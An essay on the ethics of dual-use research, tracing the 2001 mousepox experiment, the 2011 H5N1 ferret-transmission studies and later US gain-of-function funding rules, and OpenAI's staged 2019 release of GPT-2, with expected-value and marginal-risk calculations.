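Miller thinks other reasons can override the principle even where both assumptions hold. His example is supplying guns to the police so that they can defend themselves and others. The principle may not apply to this case, though, because a well-run police force will not do great harm when it has the chance. A clearer example would be publishing a method for making a vaccine that would save a million lives, knowing that someone would almost certainly use the method to kill a hundred people. Publishing would give a killer the means to do great harm, but many people would still think it right.

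Miller also says that a scientist may have less responsibility when someone else directly causes the harm, and may have none if the harm is improbable, far in the future and dependent on what many other people do. In many dual-use cases, he thinks, scientists share responsibility only for failing to take adequate precautions. This seems about right for the mousepox experiment. If someone had built a weapon from the published paper, it would be odd to call Jackson and Ramshaw mass murderers, but reasonable to ask what they had done to prevent it.

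### The doctrine of double effect

Jackson and Ramshaw did not want anyone to spread smallpox, and one tradition in ethics gives great weight to what a person intends. Thomas Aquinas held that a private person must never intend to kill, but that someone may use lethal force against an attacker if the aim is only to save their own life. Later thinkers developed this idea into the doctrine of double effect. It allows a person to cause a bad effect that would be wrong to intend, on four conditions:

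1. The act is morally good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person does not intend the bad effect.
3. The act produces the good effect directly, and not by means of the bad effect.
4. The good effect is desirable enough to make up for the bad one.

Suzanne Uniacke, in another chapter of the same collection, gives the example of a driver whose brakes fail on a hill. The driver swerves to avoid oncoming traffic and some children on a crossing, and hits a pedestrian. One can check whether the driver intended to hit the pedestrian by asking whether the plan would still have worked if the pedestrian had escaped. It would have, whereas a plan to protect others by using a bystander as a human shield would fail without the bystander in the way.

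The mousepox research passes this test easily, since it would have helped farmers just as much if no terrorist had ever heard of it. Several writers have understandably treated dual-use dilemmas as cases of double effect, but Uniacke thinks they are not standard ones. In a standard case, such as that of the driver who can see the pedestrian, the bad effect is certain or very likely and follows directly from the act. In a dual-use case, the harm may never happen, often nobody can say how likely it is, and it comes about indirectly, through another person's choice.

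That other person's choice does not end the scientist's responsibility. Uniacke imagines a bartender who takes the job knowing that, even with due care, a customer will one day drive away drunk and perhaps kill someone. The customer is at fault, but the bartender served the drinks. Someone who refuses to tell the Gestapo where a Jewish family is hiding may also foresee that the Gestapo will torture a hostage, but the refusal does not provide the means of torture. Uniacke concludes that people are responsible for what others do if they can reasonably foresee it and their own act provides the means or opportunity.

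She uses "responsible" to mean that people have to take the harm into account and be able to justify what they did. A person can be responsible in this sense without deserving blame. Public debate can easily overlook this distinction, and Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) criticizes the way people sometimes use "dual use" as a moral accusation.

Taken literally, Uniacke's test is demanding because it requires foreseeing that someone *will* do the harm, and in 2001 the most anyone could foresee was that someone might. But she offers the test as a sufficient condition for responsibility, not a necessary one, so a scientist who foresees only a risk may still be responsible. Scientists are surely responsible for some of the risks they foresee, or they could ignore any catastrophe that was less than certain.

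Fuller statements of the doctrine also require a person to get the good effect without the bad one if they can. The driver who swerves should at least sound the horn. A scientist with a harmless variant therefore has a duty to use it. Uniacke thinks that people who provide the means of harm have a stronger duty to prevent it than bystanders do.

### Where the duty to prevent harm stops

Almost any result in biology might help someone do something terrible, so the duty needs limits. The Swedish ethicist Frida Kuhlau and colleagues proposed five criteria in 2008. Scientists should try to prevent a harm when it is

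- within their professional responsibility,
- within their professional capacity and ability,
- reasonably foreseeable,
- proportionally greater than the benefits, and
- not more easily achieved by other means.

The last criterion is close to difference-making. Withholding a result is less useful if an attacker could do the same damage more easily another way.

These criteria cover a virologist's decision about whether to publish their own results, but they do not make the virologist responsible for stopping bioterrorism in general, which is a job for the police and intelligence services. Kuhlau later developed the subject in a dissertation. According to a summary on her research center's Ethics Blog, scientists should always consider the possible negative implications of their work, report activities of concern and be prepared to sometimes limit the spread of results.

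Some scientists have rejected even this much responsibility. In a 2014 paper, Douglas examines "scientific isolationism", the view that scientists may decide what to research or publish without morally assessing its likely uses. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project to build the atomic bomb, said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue later about what to do with it. The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin held that the use and misuse of knowledge was a matter for politicians, engineers and technologists.

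Douglas points out that few people would accept this from an arms manufacturer, or from a company selling chemicals that criminals can turn into drugs. He then asks whether scientific knowledge is different. One argument is that knowledge is valuable for its own sake. It may be, but isolationism follows only if that value outweighs nearly every other, and then governments should also cut spending on hospitals and schools to pay for more science. Another argument is that nobody can predict how people will use a discovery. But a government deciding whether to let companies sell weapons to rebels in a civil war also faces great uncertainty, and it still has to consider what the rebels will do with them.

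A third argument is that it makes no difference if one scientist holds back, because another will soon do the same work. Douglas doubts this, and cites the voluntary pause in certain bird flu experiments, which delayed that research by up to a year. He adds that people may have reason to stay out of a group that does wrong together, even if their own contribution is insignificant. Many people think this way about their carbon emissions. A scientist could use the same reasoning to refuse to arm a murderer, even if others were offering a weapon.

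#### The division of moral labor

The argument Douglas finds most promising starts from the idea that different people can take on different moral tasks. A lawyer argues for the client and relies on the legal system to produce a just verdict. In the same way, scientists could do research while governments and expert bodies assess the risk of misuse. This would avoid doing the work twice and give the task to people who know about security. It could also take less work, since the experts could assess a whole type of research at once.

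But this arrangement works only if regulators do their part, and Douglas notes that ethics committees mostly look at how scientists will carry out a study and seldom at how others might misuse the results. Even with excellent regulators, he thinks scientists should make at least a quick check when the risk is clear and severe, because the check takes little time, is rarely necessary and might prevent a disaster. Douglas concludes that scientists may ignore likely uses in most cases but not all. This doesn't help scientists who face a dual-use dilemma, since such dilemmas normally arise only when the risk is clear and severe.

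A biosafety committee at CSIRO and a government committee on genetic manipulation both reviewed the mousepox proposal. According to Jackson, neither raised any issue beyond the routine precautions for containing the virus. The Federation of American Scientists asks whether official approval cleared Jackson and Ramshaw of responsibility. The approval probably excuses them for going ahead with the first experiment, since they had mentioned the possibility of a lethal virus and the reviewers did not object. It does not settle what they should have done once the mice had died. To their credit, they asked for advice before they published.

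### Was it a dilemma?

The case meets the first three conditions. Mouse plagues badly damage crops, so the good use was important. A smallpox virus that could defeat the vaccine would be a grave and new harm. That harm would come from misuse by others, since mousepox itself cannot infect people.

It is less clear that the experiment had no harmless variant. The team already had a milder virus that sterilized most females in one strain of mice, but it had failed in two strains out of three, and a virus has to work in many strains to reduce the number of wild mice. The milder virus was at best a partial variant because it was safer but much less useful. A different way of sterilizing the resistant strains would have been better, but nothing in Cohen's account suggests that the team had one ready.

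The team could have skipped the test on vaccinated mice without making the work less useful to farmers, since nobody vaccinates wild mice. The test was useful because it showed that a vaccine might fail, which people planning a defense against smallpox would want to know. The scientists could have told those people privately, but then researchers elsewhere would not have received the warning that the government wanted them to have.

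Before the first experiment, the reasons for going ahead seemed to clearly outweigh the reasons against, because the mouse plagues were sure to return and the team thought a lethal virus unlikely. Publication was a harder decision, because the main benefit was now the warning and the main risk was a small chance of an enormous catastrophe. Henderson and Fenner apparently did not find it a close call. But nobody had a good estimate of the risk, and Jackson and Ramshaw were uncertain, so publication was plausibly an epistemic dilemma for them.

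The claim that publication made a difference is the weakest point. Jackson has said that four earlier papers described a similar effect in a related virus, and the *Journal of Virology* had published similar research in 1996 and 1998. If so, suppressing the paper would have kept little from a skilled attacker, apart perhaps from the result with vaccinated mice. The press coverage may have mattered more than the paper, since it reached people who do not read virology journals. The earlier papers also weaken the excuse that the first deaths were a surprise. The more closely those papers resembled the Canberra work, the easier it was to foresee that the mice would die, even though publication then made less difference.

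## The bird flu experiments of 2011 and weighing benefit against harm

Ten years after Jackson and Ramshaw reported that they had unintentionally made mousepox deadlier, two teams deliberately made the H5N1 bird flu virus easier to catch, to find out whether it could become so in nature. People rarely catch H5N1, and usually get it from birds. But it had killed about 59 percent of the people with confirmed infections, and nobody knew whether it could spread through the air between mammals.

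Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin altered the bird flu virus until it passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers use in flu experiments as stand-ins for people. The results might help health officials prepare for a pandemic, but they might also help someone start one.

### From redaction to publication

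The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature* in October 2011. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, for advice. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main finding but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. The advice was not binding, but according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, agreed with it and the journals delayed publication.

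The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, after both teams had revised their papers. All the members now favored publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and they voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

The majority had changed its mind about both the harm and the benefit. On the new evidence, the mutations did not seem to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would be of little immediate use to an attacker. New field data suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials look for dangerous strains in birds and other animals. The majority also feared that other countries would see redaction as the United States withholding useful health information, and would share less in return.

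To the six dissenters, the evidence suggested that Fouchier's virus was as lethal as the original strain. They thought the paper would help someone misuse the research in the near future. They also doubted the benefit, because H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, and officials who focused on the laboratory mutations might miss more important ones. They worried less about Kawaoka's paper because his team had worked with less virulent strains.

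The whole board agreed that there was still no workable way to give sensitive details only to people with a legitimate need for them. In December, redaction had looked like a good form of partial publication, since it would make the danger known without explaining how to create it. But without a secure way to share the redacted details, it would also have kept them from many of the officials who were supposed to use them.

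In April the US health secretary and the director of NIH accepted the board's advice. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, argued that the information had to reach the people who could use it to prepare for a pandemic. But the Dutch government was using export-control laws to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). Both papers nevertheless appeared in 2012, Kawaoka's in *Nature* and Fouchier's in *Science*.

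### If the vaccine is unlikely

In Rappert and Selgelid's collection, Miller treats the bird flu research as a second paradigm example of dual use but sees a difference from the mousepox case. Supporters argue that the research will help scientists develop vaccines against similar strains, while opponents argue, among other things, that it probably won't. The two sides therefore disagree on a scientific question before they weigh benefit against harm. Miller says that if the opponents are right, the research loses its justification. The decision would then be easy, because the scientists would be making a dangerous virus for an unlikely benefit.

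The opponents have a strong case on vaccines. *Dual-use decision making*, by the philosopher Nicholas Evans, points out that a mutation can have different, even opposite, effects depending on the virus's other genes, so a result from one laboratory strain may not hold for the next pandemic strain. Even if it does, companies still have to develop a vaccine, test it and make enough of it, and health services have to get it to people, including those in the poorer countries where a pandemic may well begin. If five such steps each had an 80 percent chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time.

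But the justification fails only if vaccines are the whole benefit, and the NSABB majority relied more on surveillance. The dissenters, however, thought the existing surveillance system could not detect a highly transmissible flu before it had spread. The experiments also showed that H5N1 could adapt to mammals. This was a useful warning, but a poor reason to publish the methods, because the redacted papers would have conveyed it too.

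Supporters of publication could also appeal to scientific freedom, an argument that does not depend on the studies leading to a vaccine. Evans (2013), in *Great Expectations*, argues that this appeal is not enough to rule out censoring the two studies.

### Douglas's calculation

Miller's argument deals with an unlikely benefit. Douglas proposes calculating expected values to compare a fairly likely benefit with an unlikely catastrophe. He uses a simplified version of the bird flu case, although he calls the virus H1N1. A scientist is considering a project to find out how to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. The knowledge could lead to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people, to both or to neither. Douglas stipulates that the knowledge has no other uses, that nobody else will make the discovery and that no other moral reasons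 apply.

He puts the chance of a vaccine at 0.5 and the chance of an attack at 0.05, and treats the two as independent. The probability of a vaccine without an attack is then 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. The last column of the table adds up to the project's expected value.

| Outcome | Net lives saved | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 5,000 | 0.475 | 2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | −100,000 | 0.025 | −2,500 |
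| Vaccine and attack | −95,000 | 0.025 | −2,375 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.475 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **−2,500** |

On average, the project costs 2,500 lives. Abandoning it costs none, so the procedure recommends abandoning it.

Comparing the expected lives saved and lost gives the same answer more quickly. The vaccine is expected to save 0.5 × 5,000, or 2,500 lives, and an attack is expected to kill 0.05 × 100,000, or 5,000 people. The project therefore breaks even when the chance of an attack is 0.025, half of what Douglas assumes. At the chance Douglas assumes, even a certain vaccine would save only 5,000 lives, equal to the expected deaths from an attack.

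The same arithmetic illustrates Miller's point. An attack would kill 20 times as many people as the vaccine would save, so the project is worth doing only if the chance of an attack is less than one-twentieth of the chance of a vaccine. If the chance of a vaccine is 0.1, the chance of an attack must be below 0.005, and if there is no chance of a vaccine, any risk of an attack is too high.

Suppose the scientist could run a safer version of the project, perhaps with a weakened strain, that has a 0.4 chance of leading to the vaccine and a 0.01 chance of leading to the attack. On average, the vaccine would save 2,000 lives and the attack would take 1,000, for a net gain of 1,000 lives. This version gives up some of the benefit, so it is a partial variant and does not dominate the original project, but it is better than both the original project and doing nothing. A scientist who considered only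 whether to go ahead with the original plan would have stopped, and on average 1,000 more people would have died than with the safer version.

In real cases, someone else might make the discovery anyway. Suppose a rival has a 60 percent chance of doing so, and that a second team's work would add neither benefit nor harm. Holding back then has an expected loss of 1,500 lives, compared with 2,500 for going ahead. The possible rival reduces the difference the scientist's choice makes, but holding back is still better.

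### Six objections

Douglas discusses six objections to this procedure. He considers how much of the procedure would remain if they were correct, without trying to settle whether they are.

One difficulty in weighing benefit against harm is that no common scale covers everything that matters. Lives are easy to count, but a terrorist attack also causes illness, and the security measures that follow it take up people's time and reduce their privacy. Whether anyone can compare one person's well-being with another's is controversial. Douglas suggests using the best scale available and treating the result as an imperfect guide. For example, the scientist could count quality-adjusted life years, which give a year in poor health less weight than a year in good health, and then consider whether anything the scale leaves out justifies a different decision.

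He gives much the same reply to the objection that nobody knows the probabilities. The scientist should use the best estimates and may prefer an option whose odds are better known. This is less convincing for bird flu, where the estimates may be too vague to guide anyone. If experts put the chance of an attack somewhere between 0.001 and 0.1, the expected value of Douglas's project ranges from a gain of 2,400 lives to a loss of 7,500. The true range may be even wider, since Smithson, in Rappert and Selgelid's collection, reports that when people give a range they are 90 percent sure of, it typically contains the right answer less than half the time. He recommends giving experts a range and asking how likely it is to contain the answer, since people are better at that. The calculation is still of some use because it shows that experts should concentrate on whether the chance of an attack is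 above or below 0.025.

People's estimates may also be biased. People tend to exaggerate dangers they have recently experienced and to underestimate harms that affect very large numbers of people. Douglas points out that intuition is subject to the same biases, which are harder to detect there than in a written estimate that others can correct. If people were known to underestimate the chance of disasters, the procedure could give disasters extra weight.

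Doing all this properly takes time, money and expertise that scientists could use for something else. Douglas therefore distinguishes the standard for a right decision from the method for reaching one. Even if the right option is always the one with the highest expected value, scientists may do best to follow a simple rule, such as ignoring misuse unless there is a clear and present risk of it, and to leave hard cases to an expert committee. The bird flu papers were a hard case under any such rule, and a committee considered them only after the teams had finished the experiments.

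The last two objections are more fundamental, because they imply that the option with the highest expected value may be wrong. Some people think it is right to avoid risk. Douglas imagines a finding with an even chance of a good use worth 100 and, independently, an even chance of a bad use worth minus 100. Publishing and not publishing both have an expected value of zero, but only publishing could end in disaster, so a cautious person would not publish. Others think the scientist's relation to the harm matters. The scientist would foresee an attack without intending it, a distinction from the doctrine of double effect, and the attacker would be the main wrongdoer. On this view, deaths in an attack should count for less in the scientist's decision.

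Douglas replies that expected value can still be the default, and that anyone who wants to depart from it can add weights to the calculation. In the flu example, the choice of weights changes which projects should be approved. Someone who gives deaths in an attack less than half their full weight should approve the original project, which the unweighted calculation rejects, while someone who gives them more than double weight should reject even the safer version. Both people accept Douglas's probabilities, and the calculation shows exactly where they disagree, but it cannot establish which weight is right.

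### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is an alternative for people who distrust such calculations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the basic idea as "better safe than sorry". Steve Clarke, in Rappert and Selgelid's collection, says there are at least 20 versions and sorts them by how they relate to cost-benefit analysis.

Some versions of the precautionary principle only correct how benefit is weighed against harm. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Douglas's procedure already meets this requirement, since it counts even unlikely attacks.

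Other versions of the precautionary principle assign the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 places it on those who want to go ahead with an activity. In the flu example, the scientist would have to show that the chance of an attack was below 0.025, instead of critics having to show that it was above. This could settle a case in which the experts' range of estimates includes the break-even point, as long as everyone accepted where the burden was placed.

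Strong versions of the precautionary principle do not weigh benefit against harm. A 1994 conference on the protection of the seas declared that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about safety is sufficient to stop an activity. This rule would stop both Douglas's project and the safer version, however many lives the vaccine might save.

Clarke's main objection is that a strong principle, applied consistently, forbids everything. It would stop a country short of energy from building nuclear plants, which might have accidents, from burning more fossil fuel, which worsens climate change, and from asking people to use less power, which might cause unrest. Flu research has the same problem, because studying H5N1 might help a terrorist, but not studying it might leave the world unprepared for a natural pandemic, which is also a very serious worst case. Clarke argues that setting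 a threshold for which risks count does not solve this, because nobody knows in advance where to set it.

People often fail to notice the contradiction because they look at one risk at a time. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Clarke cites an estimate that this led to 350 additional road deaths in the last three months of the year, more than the 266 people who died on the four hijacked planes. He worries that the word "dilemma" encourages the same narrow view, since it suggests that the only choice is whether to go ahead with a single project. Someone thinking this way would miss options like the safer version of the flu project.

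Kuhlau, Höglund and colleagues (2011), in *A Precautionary Principle for Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences*, argue that scientists have an obligation to develop and follow precautionary measures when there is serious and credible concern that legitimate research threatens human health and security. Clarke finds this version of the principle too vague. If it means that serious risks call for serious remedies, ordinary weighing already implies as much. If it means that research must wait until scientists have addressed every concern, it has the same problem as other strong versions. If it is a reminder to consider misuse, Clarke wants evidence that scientists would otherwise ignore it.

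There is some evidence that scientists need such a reminder, since Oppenheimer and Guillemin both thought the uses of their work were for others to worry about. Kuhlau and colleagues say they want a flexible moral principle that raises awareness and leads to practical routines, and reading the principle as a reminder comes closest to that. The principle is useful as a reminder, but it would not have helped the NSABB decide how to vote, because by then everyone on the board was already thinking about misuse.

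### American rules on funding

Governments have to turn these ideas into rules that an official can apply to a grant proposal. According to NIH, the US government paused this type of research in 2014 and spent three years reviewing its risks and benefits. The work became known as "gain-of-function" research because it gives a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities. In 2017, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms*, which advised agencies on how to review proposals to create or use pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted the same principles in a funding framework that December.

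Two of the principles closely match conditions for a dual-use dilemma. One required the potential benefits to society to justify the potential risks, so reviewers had to weigh them against each other. The other required that no feasible, equally effective method could answer the same question with less risk.

The second test did not cover safer methods that were slightly less effective. Suppose the chance of an attack from Douglas's original project were 0.02. The project would then save 500 lives on average, so its benefits would exceed its risks. The safer version would save 1,000, but it would not count as equally effective because its chance of producing the vaccine would be 0.4 rather than 0.5. The original project could therefore pass both tests even though a better option was available.

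In 2024 the government issued a single policy on dual-use research and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, combining rules from separate documents. In May 2025 Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for new rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

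The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20 and released on July 28. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, changing which species it infects and making a vaccine less effective. The ferret experiments would almost certainly fall under the ban if someone proposed them today. The mousepox test on vaccinated mice would match one of the outcomes, but reviewers would have to decide whether a virus harmless to people could do significant harm to society.

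Research that only might have one of these outcomes can still get funding if an independent review body concludes that it does not meet the definition. The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up this body and 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place.

The 2026 policy states that the benefits of the most dangerous research clearly do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research in any circumstance. Yet a footnote to the definition of dangerous research says that reviewers should weigh a project's possible contribution to medicines and vaccines against its possible harm to society. If that weighing helps decide what counts as "dangerous", reviewers will face the same question that split the NSABB 12 to 6.

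The policy also has no explicit test for a safer alternative. Instead, researchers whose work might be dangerous must submit a plan to change the experiment to ensure that it is not dangerous. The 2017 test was whether a safer method could answer the same question, but the new requirement applies even if the safer experiment answers a less useful one. That is the main drawback of the change, and Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports warnings from infectious disease experts that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks.

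The ban does not apply to purely computational work. Researchers may develop software that designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. The policy applies if they plan to make one of those agents in a laboratory.

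## GPT-2 in 2019 and whether withholding makes a difference

A government board asked the bird flu teams, who wanted to publish, to leave some details out. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI withheld some of its own work without such a request. It published a paper describing GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it, but did not release the full version of the model.

GPT-2 was crude by later standards. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. It learned only by predicting the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It produced reasonable passages on familiar subjects about half the time, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI hoped the technology would lead to writing assistants and better translation,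 but feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and automate abusive posts and spam.

### A release in four stages

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions.

| Release | Parameters | Credibility score (out of 10) |
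|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | none given |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI admitted in February that it was not sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications. According to MIT Technology Review, some AI researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

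The company used the time to look for misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, divide likely abusers into amateurs, people with moderate programming skills, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. On public forums they found people who discussed misuse but seemed to understand little about the technology, and no sign of anyone carrying it out. This evidence is weakest for the most dangerous group, since state-sponsored hackers seldom plan on public forums.

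Two other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's best detector recognized the full model's text with about 95 percent accuracy, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need at least 99.9 percent. If a detector were wrong about 5 percent of human-written posts, it would flag 50,000 of every million. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that the detector was also dual use, because a propagandist with a copy could learn to evade it.

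OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on November 5, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI said its output was only slightly more credible than the August version's and that it had still seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, other groups had released larger models.

### Convincing readers and changing their minds

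The Cornell researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, had already tested whether GPT-2 could write credible news. *Not Your Father's Bots*, their *Foreign Affairs* article reprinted in Al Majalla, describes the experiment. They gave the model the first two paragraphs of a *New York Times* story about the seizure of a North Korean ship, generated 20 continuations and picked the three most convincing. They then had 500 people read the real opening, followed by either the rest of the real story or one of the three continuations. The real story seemed credible to 83 percent of the people who read it, compared with 58 to 72 percent for the continuations. People were about as willing to share the least credible continuation as the real story.

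The real opening and the selection by hand both helped GPT-2, but a propagandist could use the same methods. The result is also hard to use as an argument for withholding the largest model, because Kreps and McCain used a smaller version that anyone could download. If that version already convinced most readers, withholding the largest one could prevent only the additional harm from somewhat better text.

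Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, found that people were largely unable to tell AI text from human text, but that reading it did little to change their views on policy. Brundage worked for OpenAI. Kreps and McCain warned against taking too much comfort from such results in *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, published by Brookings. They pointed out that the Russian operation during the 2016 American election aimed to entrench people's attitudes rather than change them, and that a flood of false stories might make people stop listening altogether.

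Later models were more persuasive. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Goldstein and colleagues that tested propaganda written by GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. After reading it, 43.5 percent of people agreed with the claim it made, compared with 24.4 percent of a control group.

Propagandists have also used such models. The Russian operation in 2016 had needed a staff of 400 to publish almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. *Generative propaganda* found that after a propaganda site with ties to Russia adopted AI, it produced more disinformation on a wider range of subjects, and its articles remained as persuasive as before. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) studied another pro-Russian campaign, which spread stories through a network of imitation news sites,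 and found that some texts still contained the instructions given to the model. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to write almost 100 fabricated stories under the names of seven imaginary reporters. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes a researcher who says legitimate outlets published some of these stories.

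The effect of all this material on a country is much harder to show. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports a count of 220 AI-generated political advertisements before the November 2026 elections, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 for the 2024 elections. Many of these advertisements show invented scenes, which GPT-2 could not have made. Yet they did not sway voters, according to Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Experts quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and less trust. OpenAI was therefore right about what people would do with text generators, though the best evidence concerns later models and shows an increase in volume more clearly than an effect on elections.

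### Whether disinformation is harmful enough

One might object that calling a text generator "dual use" stretches the term. Misuse of a germ could kill millions, and nobody expects a fake news story to do that. Miller's narrowest definition, which requires weapons of mass destruction, would exclude GPT-2.

The philosopher Julian Koplin rejected this objection in 2023. He argued that the amount of harm a technology could do matters morally, rather than the mechanism. Disinformation makes it harder for people to know what is true, which interferes with their ability to run their own lives and choose a government. It can also breed cynicism and extremism. Koplin counted careless use as well, such as filling the internet with unchecked text from a model that, in one test, described a mixture of cranberry and grape juice as poisonous. But he agreed that the term would lose its usefulness if it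 covered every technology with a remote risk of misuse.

Koplin is right that a harm can be grave without involving deaths. But if the degree of harm is what matters, there must be evidence that it is high, and the evidence from elections is mixed. People wrote propaganda long before computers, and Koplin accepts that only the ease and scale are new. That can be enough, because Miller's condition allows for means that are new in quantity. If a handful of people can now do what took 400 people in 2016, text generators can fairly be called dual-use. The case for calling GPT-2 dual-use is weaker, since a person still had to choose three usable stories out of 20.

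### If someone else will release it

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published one the same size as the model OpenAI was still withholding.

Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that their work was not unique. They said the students had no previous experience with language models and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so many others could do the same. They also thought large models were the best defense against AI-generated text. The students' training data proved useful in its own right, and in 2023 people were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created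 by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

"Someone else will do it" is a claim about difference-making, and a little algebra shows what follows from it. Let B be the expected benefit of a release and H the expected harm. Let b be the probability that the benefit would come about anyway, and h the probability that the harm would. Releasing gives B − H. Holding back gives bB − hH, because other people may produce the same effects. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference the release makes:

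(1 − b)B − (1 − h)H

The formula assumes that a second release adds nothing to the first. In Douglas's flu example, B is 2,500 lives and H is 5,000.

| Case | b | h | Benefit added | Harm added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else will act | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 5,000 | −2,500 |
| Both are likely anyway | 0.8 | 0.8 | 500 | 1,000 | −500 |
| Mainly the harm is likely anyway | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2,000 | 500 | +1,500 |

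When b and h are equal, the difference is (1 − b)(B − H). As with the rival flu team, the likelihood that someone else will release the thing lowers the stakes but does not reverse the answer. It can reverse the answer only if other people would replace the benefit and the harm at different rates. For that to happen in this example, the benefit must be more than twice as likely as the harm to depend on the release.

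The rates can also favor withholding. Suppose the benefit is 5,000 and the harm 2,500, so release seems to do more good than harm. If responsible users would probably get the technology anyway (b = 0.9) and criminals probably would not (h = 0.2), releasing it adds only 500 to the benefit but 2,000 to the harm. OpenAI's agreements to share GPT-2 with four research institutions moved slightly toward this situation, since they secured some of the benefit without a public release.

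For GPT-2, h depended on who the abuser was. A government that could employ 400 propagandists could easily find $50,000, so withholding the model did little to stop it. An amateur spammer could not have built a copy and had to wait for someone to publish one. After the Brown students published theirs, both b and h were close to 1 for almost everyone, and OpenAI's final release in November could change very little. Later debates about open models commonly used the term "marginal risk" for this kind of comparison with what is already available.

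A developer can also change these probabilities. OpenAI's paper showed that the method worked and explained much of it, which made replication easier. Withholding the model then gave the Brown students a reason to copy it.

Their claim about defense is only partly convincing. In May OpenAI had published a large sample of text from all four versions, so researchers could train detectors on the largest model's output without the model itself. OpenAI's own best detector was based on a different model. But a propagandist can fine-tune a text generator to make its writing harder to detect, and after one such change the accuracy of a simpler detector fell to 76 percent. Researchers who had the model could produce and study such text themselves, so the published sample was a partial variant.

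### The value of delay

The formula counts an effect as either happening anyway or not, and ignores when it happens. Suppose a model does 10 points of good and 4 of harm every month. Releasing it now gives a net 360 points over five years. Waiting six months gives only 324 if nothing else changes. But if people use those months to prepare and reduce the later harm to 3 points a month, waiting gives 378. The total is the same if the delay ends because a rival releases the model. Withholding can therefore be worthwhile even when it is sure to fail eventually, as long as people use the delay to prepare.

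*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes GPT-2's staged release as a way to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It recommends independent audits during such a release and suggests that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors can report unflattering findings without fear of losing their access. The nine months of GPT-2's staged release produced research on detection and a template legal agreement for sharing unreleased systems, but nobody has shown that these reduced later harm.

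A leak may also cut a planned delay short. In 2022, Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on its own servers. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

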